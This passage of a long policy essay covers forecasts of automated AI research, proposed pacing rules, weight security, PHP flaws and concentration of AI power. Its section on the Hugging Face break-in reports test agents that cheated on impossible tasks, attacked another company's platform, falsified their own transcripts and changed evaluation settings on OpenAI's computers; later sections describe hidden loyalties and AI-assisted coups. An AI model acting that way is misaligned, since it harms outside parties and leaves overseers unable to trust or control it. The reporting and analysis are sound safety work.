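That leads to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is about 15 months and the date is November 2027.

The finishing line matters less than one might expect. The group's full model puts it at 32x in the median case, and using that figure adds only about three and a half months. The starting point matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. When Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, surveyed its staff in April 2026, the average answer (a geometric mean) was 4x. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing these and other estimates. Here is the same calculation with each starting point:

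| Current speed-up | Months to 20x if the excess doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR study, low end) | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x (METR study, high end) | 33 | 23 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 21 | 15 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff) | 13 | 9 |

The results range from spring 2027 to spring 2030, and both dates are consistent with the exponential trend.

The doubling time is even less certain. Anthropic's surveys gave 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold and doubled roughly every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always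 exaggerate the excess by the same proportion. A bigger worry is that the 2025 figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 2026 figure is a mean from a different survey.

The three forecasters also disagreed after adding everything the simple calculation leaves out. Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. He expected unknown mistakes in the model and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead suspected that AI systems might become technically skilled faster than they became trustworthy, in which case companies couldn't safely hand over the work.

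### The revision to 2027

Three months later the same group moved its dates earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical pace on well-specified tasks, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

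Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned backwards from METR's figure:

1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more computing power. If software alone caused the acceleration, software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty.
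2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Ajeya Cotra's rough figure was ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, which fits. Step 2 is sensitive to labour's weight, though. Kwa's model sets that weight at 35% at most, and at that share the same software speed-up would take 7 to 23 times as much labour. Cotra's figure of ten also covers research as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with the August figures for coding. Putting it into the August formula anyway would leave about one doubling to go.

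In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's result into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The August extrapolation to 2028 was for automated coding, an easier milestone, so the forecast has shifted by more than the difference in dates. The new forecast holds only if nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

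The forecasters got July or September 2027 by extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending the labour speed-ups that staff report. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The forecasters also couldn't work out why their August model had been so wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its next predictions.

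METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is that benchmark scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check the size of the acceleration better than its cause, but a forecast that it will continue depends on identifying the cause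 correctly.

### Evidence from OpenAI, and later dates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, estimates how many research tasks AI agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming jobs for the software that runs finished models.

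This unevenness matters because the slowest part of the work limits overall progress. If AI did 46% of all research and people did the rest, Kwa's formula would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9 times. The real figure could be higher or lower, since OpenAI counted only tasks that researchers had handed to agents. Longer work still needs people. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

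OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. In an earlier report on the subject, published in September, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the amount of code written or the number of experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Kwa's model gives a later date, with a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. His inputs describe January 2026, so 2032 is probably too late if the acceleration at Anthropic lasts. The model reaches this date without any self-sustaining explosion. Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will have superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. So a person who rejects everything the AI Futures Project assumes about research taste could still expect AI to automate AI research within a decade.

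Ord's forecast, with its median of 2038, is much wider. It also concerns AI powerful enough to take over the world, which might come well after AI research is automated. Ord wrote before METR's visit to Anthropic, and the new evidence is a good reason to shift some probability towards earlier dates. It is a weaker reason to rule out later dates, because trends can break. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by years within one quarter. Some researchers doubt the whole idea. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote earlier in 2026 that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", according to Scientific American.

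### What the proposed delays would buy

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down to give risk prevention time to catch up with capabilities. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block training runs or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

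The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Dario Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line within a wide range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient, which few people would want to ban. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous and may soon be possible.

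Anthropic has started with smaller steps of its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The six-week training delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a waiting period would, though it sounds like the larger sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of only two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, and the delayed model can use the findings. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a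 similar analysis for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60–90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

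Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that made many small upgrades might rarely trigger it. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other.

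Limiting computing power would do more to slow the process. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64% and moves most of the difference to serving customers and to safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion in AI capabilities by a year. An auditor would have to check how each company used its chips, and some uses are hard to classify because an experiment can improve both safety and capabilities. A company could also hide chips or misreport their use.

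In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest several other rules, including a temporary halt to capability improvements and a requirement that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They believe the US government could impose some form of pacing now with almost no preparation. They think a limit on the total risk each company may create would be better in principle, but it would require competent outside assessors, who would take time to train.

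Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection, as the article's title indicates, is that a broad list of precursors could cover systems that people already use. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That would spare most existing products, but its drafters would have to decide where in Amodei's range of activities the ban begins.

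### Before the loop closes and afterwards

Because people still take part in AI research, companies and governments have points at which they can intervene. Managers decide which models to train and release, staff can object, and evaluators can follow the work at a speed they understand. Companies can also choose to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

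Most of these measures weaken once AI does all the research. Evaluators would have to judge work that arrives faster than they can read it, and a misaligned AI researcher could sabotage safety experiments or give the next model its own goals. Lifland and colleagues favour restricting research to older models partly because this delays the point at which AI can do either. Control over chips should last longer, since AI researchers need computing power as much as human ones do. But auditors can enforce a cap only if they know where the chips are and how they are being used, so companies need to start recording this beforehand. A waiting period could also remain partly effective. If progress became twice as fast, each 60-day wait would hold back about as much improvement as four months used to bring.

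When this work must start depends on the forecast. Suppose it takes a year to prepare a law and train its auditors. If AI research automates itself in July 2027, that work had to begin in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI. If it happens on Kwa's median date, the work could start as late as 2031. Logging how a company uses its chips is cheaper and needs no law, so it makes sense under either forecast.

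Warning thresholds may not give much notice. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as the plausible cause. The company told investors it might reach that point imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If experts with inside access can't agree on whether a company has crossed a threshold, a law that applies only after the crossing may take effect late.

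### Who gains from a slower race?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small firm that builds many custom models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

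The charge is strongest against rules that apply to everyone. A rule that covers only the most capable models would not affect most small firms, although it would also miss some dangerous uses of small models that anyone can download and modify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Still, a waiting period could keep the leading companies in their current order, with Anthropic at or near the top. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how the race is run. This objection supports giving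 the decisions to a public body, and it applies equally to voluntary delays, which a company can end whenever it likes.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Amodei thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, but Zvi Mowshowitz complains that he gives no argument for this.

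The value of a delay depends on how close safety researchers are to a solution, which is disputed. If they are a year or two away, a one-year cap on computing power could prevent a large share of the risk, and even four months would help. If they are ten years away, four months would be useful mainly as practice. Larsen and Dean don't expect their one-year delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a longer-lasting agreement in place.

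## How urgent are the security gaps, and how fast can they be closed?

Slowing AI research could also give people time to improve security, which has three separate gaps. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. AI agents could act outside the limits their developers set. AI now finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. Agents and software flaws both led to break-ins during 2026, and the strongest protection against theft is unlikely to be ready before 2028.

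### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explained why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a model cost about half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently.

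Weights are easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. They fill terabytes, so security staff have a fair chance of noticing someone copying them out, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. RAND's report lists 38 ways to steal them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's firm. RAND asked experts how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

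| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations |

RAND thought the measures for the highest security level could take five years to put in place, SecurityWeek reported. Some of them needed hardware that didn't yet exist and that would keep the weights secure even while the model was running. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the strongest attackers. Commercial models have to be connected so that customers can use them.

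The most recent public assessment of the companies' security dates from August 2026, and compares them with the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario had its fictional leading company at level three of RAND's security scheme by then. Lifland and colleagues concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve that rating, mainly because level three should cover insiders and neither company was secure against its own AI agents. They acknowledged that it is unclear how agents fit into RAND's scheme, and thought the companies might rate higher if only the security of their model weights counted. Their conclusion is therefore weaker evidence about theft than it first appears.

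For level five, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 requirements and aims for protection against leading states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, which take longest to prepare. Those dates roughly match RAND's five years, but they look late beside the forecasts in the previous section. If AI outperforms the best human research teams in 2027, work that takes five years would have had to start in 2022, two years before RAND published its report. If that happens in 2032, the work could start in 2027. In the 2027 case, companies would have to rely on quicker measures, such as interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. RAND places these at level three.

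Even if the weights were perfectly protected, the research behind them would still be exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to obtain the techniques that improve AI systems. Some can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen, so a rival state that failed to steal the weights could still use these techniques to catch up.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

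In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, investigate on its premises. They published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

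On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of how well its models exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by accident, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. That evening, one of them set up a message board that the others could reach. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files and dividing up the work. By the afternoon of July 11, about 700 of them were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

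The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The attack was also unnecessary, because they had already found a way to produce correct answers by cheating. But they believed that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them, a check OpenAI had never built. A developer would struggle to predict that a false belief about a test would lead agents from cheating to attacking another company.

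The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some entries didn't match what the agent had done. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, but it matters because people supervise agents partly by reading these transcripts.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact any nonpublic information. They say the redactions removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their account of the motives of the agents they were investigating is probably less certain than their rough count of those agents.

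The investigation did not cover a second break-in. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The two-week pause in training mentioned in the previous section followed a compromise of OpenAI's research systems.

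OpenAI published its own technical report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers didn't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

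Part of the remedy is ordinary engineering. A company can separate its agents properly, restrict their access to the internet and sound an alarm when hundreds of them start communicating. But with enough agents, some will get through any imperfect barrier. If a barrier stops 999 attempts in every 1,000 and 10,000 agents each try once, about ten will get through, and they may be able to show the others how. A more reliable solution would be agents that report an impossible task instead of breaking rules to finish it. That requires research into how training produces the rule-breaking, and nobody knows how long it will take. METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes, which could at least narrow down the cause.

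### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

A developer first noticed signs of the more serious flaw in 2024 while repairing another fault, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could turn it into a working attack, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't reach one, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

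AI made it urgent to fix a flaw in PHP, because three teams using AI reported it within two weeks of each other, and attackers with similar tools might find it too. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported it on August 24. The flaw was one of two that had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

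The developers spent ten weeks on the repairs, working around the clock towards the end, while the largest web hosts prepared in secret. On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. The leak forced the developers to release the fixes the next day, as reported in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026).

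Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fixes. ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026) describes disruption to government services and websites in Britain, Finland and Japan. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also restricted access temporarily. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and whether it had installed.

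Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's statement that one of its decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fix was released. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaw. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's record doesn't contradict this, but defenders had lost their lead before the public had a fix.

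By October 22 there had been millions of attempts, as Riley reported in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026). Few are known to have succeeded. Late that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of break-ins. The most serious known campaign, apparently Chinese and AI-assisted, took over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government, according to the security firm Dream. (An earlier count, from Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, was 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.)

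The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe, and some people in the industry have asked whether the response was excessive. We can't tell from the low number of victims, because the early repairs and shutdowns also kept attackers out. Zack Whittaker credits the secrecy before the release, but also luck. The flaws were hard to exploit, particularly on a busy website, where other visitors' requests interfere, but the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

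### How quickly repairs arrive

PHP's developers needed 71 days from the first report of a working attack to the release. Other projects have moved much faster, with mixed results.

cPanel, which makes software for managing web hosting, took much longer to recognise a serious flaw than to fix it. In April 2026, it released a fix about 28 hours after confirming the flaw, but attackers had by then been using it for about two months. Patch Day Alert, a security blog, cites reports that someone had told the company about the flaw roughly two weeks before the announcement, and that the company first replied that nothing was wrong.

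A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. When WordPress, the website software, patched a critical flaw in July, attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Few administrators can read a warning, test an update and install it in that time. WordPress avoided this delay by forcing automatic updates, as Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains. Many PHP servers, by contrast, were running outdated versions when the October patches came out, as Arghire noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

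Faster repairs carry their own risk, because a small team that hurries one repair may have to redo it while other work waits. Arghire reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) that on November 19, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because an October repair was incomplete. Another flaw had become public two days after the October release and went unrepaired for about four weeks, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

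Hurried updates can also bring down the systems they are meant to protect. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency suffered an outage that the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages in the same week, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. An official has publicly blamed only one of these outages on patching, so it is still unclear how often this happens. The risk is a good reason to test updates on a few machines first, although testing also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

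### What money can buy, and who would pay

Much of this work needs money and attention more than new ideas. Organisations can keep lists of the software they run and turn on automatic updates. AI companies can keep model weights off laptops. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reported that researchers sometimes still stored them there.

Paying the people who maintain free software looks especially cheap. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the volunteers and contractors who handle PHP's security reports as a small group with limited time and resources. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 flaws. It also had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier report or described something nobody could reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but people make every decision and work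 on every repair. By the three-factor formula, a few extra salaries here could do far more good than the same sum spread over the whole security industry.

Money would not have prevented all of the delay, because the PHP team also had to change how it makes decisions. It is now moving from consensus towards majority votes, which costs almost nothing. By contrast, the highest security level requires buildings and new hardware, which even a very rich company has to wait for.

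People have the least incentive to pay for security when its benefits are spread most widely. A company that funds PHP bears the whole cost of its contribution, while everyone who uses the language benefits, including its competitors. Large technology companies contribute little, according to Whittaker. OpenAI did include PHP in its Patch the Planet programme, which led to the Calif audit. The owner of a neglected website also has little incentive to fix it, because attackers may use its server mainly to attack other people. Companies that sell protection put paying customers first. When WordPress repaired its July flaw, Wordfence gave its paying customers extra protection the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later.

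AI companies have a commercial reason to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable property. But if someone used a stolen model to make a weapon, most of the victims would be people outside the company. Each company is therefore likely to spend less on security than would be best for the public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest security level, which would give the government a part in decisions about security.

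### Can defenders keep up with attackers?

Security looks like the most tractable of the four sources of risk. A company can protect its own servers without waiting for a rival or a foreign government to agree, and every fix helps.

Attackers also improve, and RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so a company can drop a level without changing anything. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. If criminal groups became as capable as state agencies are now, a system built for level three would need level four protections to keep stopping them.

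As a simplified case, suppose attackers have a 5% chance each week of discovering a flaw that developers are secretly repairing. Over ten weeks, about as long as the PHP work took, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If better AI doubles the weekly chance to 10%, the ten-week chance rises to 65%. To get back to 40%, the developers have to finish in just under five weeks. Each further doubling cuts the time they have roughly in half again.

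AI can speed up some of that work, such as writing and testing a fix. It helps less with getting a committee to agree, convincing a company that a reported flaw is real, or getting the owners of neglected websites to install an update. Disagreement delayed the PHP fix, and cPanel's was reportedly delayed because the company didn't believe the flaw was real. Such delays will limit defenders more as the technical work gets faster. Forced updates remove the wait for website owners, but they also send any faulty fix to everyone at once.

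Defenders have one lasting advantage, because old software contains a limited number of flaws and a proper repair removes a flaw for every future attacker. If defenders get the best AI models first and search the most widely used programs thoroughly, attacks on those programs could become harder within a few years. The danger would then be greatest during the transition, while AI is finding old flaws faster than people can repair them. The length of that transition is hard to estimate. PHP has had several outside audits since 2024, as well as scans with AI models, and developers were still patching critical flaws in November 2026.

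## When could control of advanced AI become dangerously concentrated, and what would prevent it?

Most security work keeps outsiders away from powerful AI systems. It does much less about the people who legitimately control those systems, and there may be few of them. The danger depends on how far ahead the leading developers get and what a lead would let them do.

### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

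Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the largest American AI developers were using in December 2025. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, based its estimates on financial filings, disclosures about electricity use and its own study of data centres. It measures computing power as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would do the same work.

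| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

No developer dominates, and the top two are too close to rank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that all five developers together probably used less than half. Their share may be rising quickly, though. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

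Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use, which modestly limits what either could do against the owners' wishes.

Weaker competitors are close behind the leaders. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found the previous October. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Three days later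 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158. The lag is longer in hacking and cyber defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and a British government analysis puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The same lag in months matters more as progress speeds up. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lag covers as much progress as eight months did at the earlier pace.

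The gap between released and unreleased models is harder to measure, because outsiders mostly learn about it afterwards. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. Redwood Research thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Safety concerns have the opposite effect, since a company may reasonably withhold its most dangerous systems. Some companies already use models they have not released.

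### From a lead in AI to power

Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, which contains the Apex story, describes three routes to power: seizing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, and interfering with what other people can find out. The specialists she consulted disagree about which route matters most.

A company would have to become far larger than any today to dominate through economic power, because none earns even 1% of world income. But about half of world income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a company whose AI could replace most workers would have an enormous market. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. That reason would weaken if a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, much as oil revenue can make a government less accountable.

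In the extreme case, one country outgrows all the others combined. Hadshar thinks that country would need to start with more than half of the world's output, give up much of its trade and stop its technology from spreading. A country that managed all this and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3% would take about 20 years to reach 99% of world output. Even if its economy doubled every year, it would take about seven years, so other countries would have much longer to respond than they would to a coup.

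Interference with information could start sooner. AI advisers might favour the company that built them, as in the Apex story, even if nobody intended it. Lobbyists could also use AI to tailor a campaign to each legislator. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself, but it could make the other two easier.

### How AI could make coups easier

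Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, explains how AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, such as weapons design and political strategy.

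Each of these makes the others easier. A chief executive whose company uses AI systems that do research and obey every order can tell them to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, with no human engineer left to object. A president with sole access to a superhuman strategist can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

Forethought describes four ways to use military AI in a coup and also considers more conventional takeovers. These routes have different preconditions.

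| Path | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to seize power, and its rules let it obey | Autonomous weapons in wide use, with a flawed chain of command |
| Military AI acts on a hidden loyalty | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and tampering that may have happened much earlier |
| A group hacks military AI | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and a large lead in hacking |
| A group secretly builds its own force | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with little human help |
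| A leader dismantles checks on the office, or officers stage a conventional coup | No autonomous weapons, but AI that is good at surveillance, legal work or persuasion |

The secret army needs transformative AI, and the other three military paths also need armed forces to rely heavily on autonomous weapons. Hadshar cites a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, that gives a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Fielding one such weapon is far from having a force that could take a capital, though that force might not have to be large. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

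A small force can carry out a coup if everyone else believes it has already succeeded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Such a coup could happen without robots if the army depends on one source of advice.

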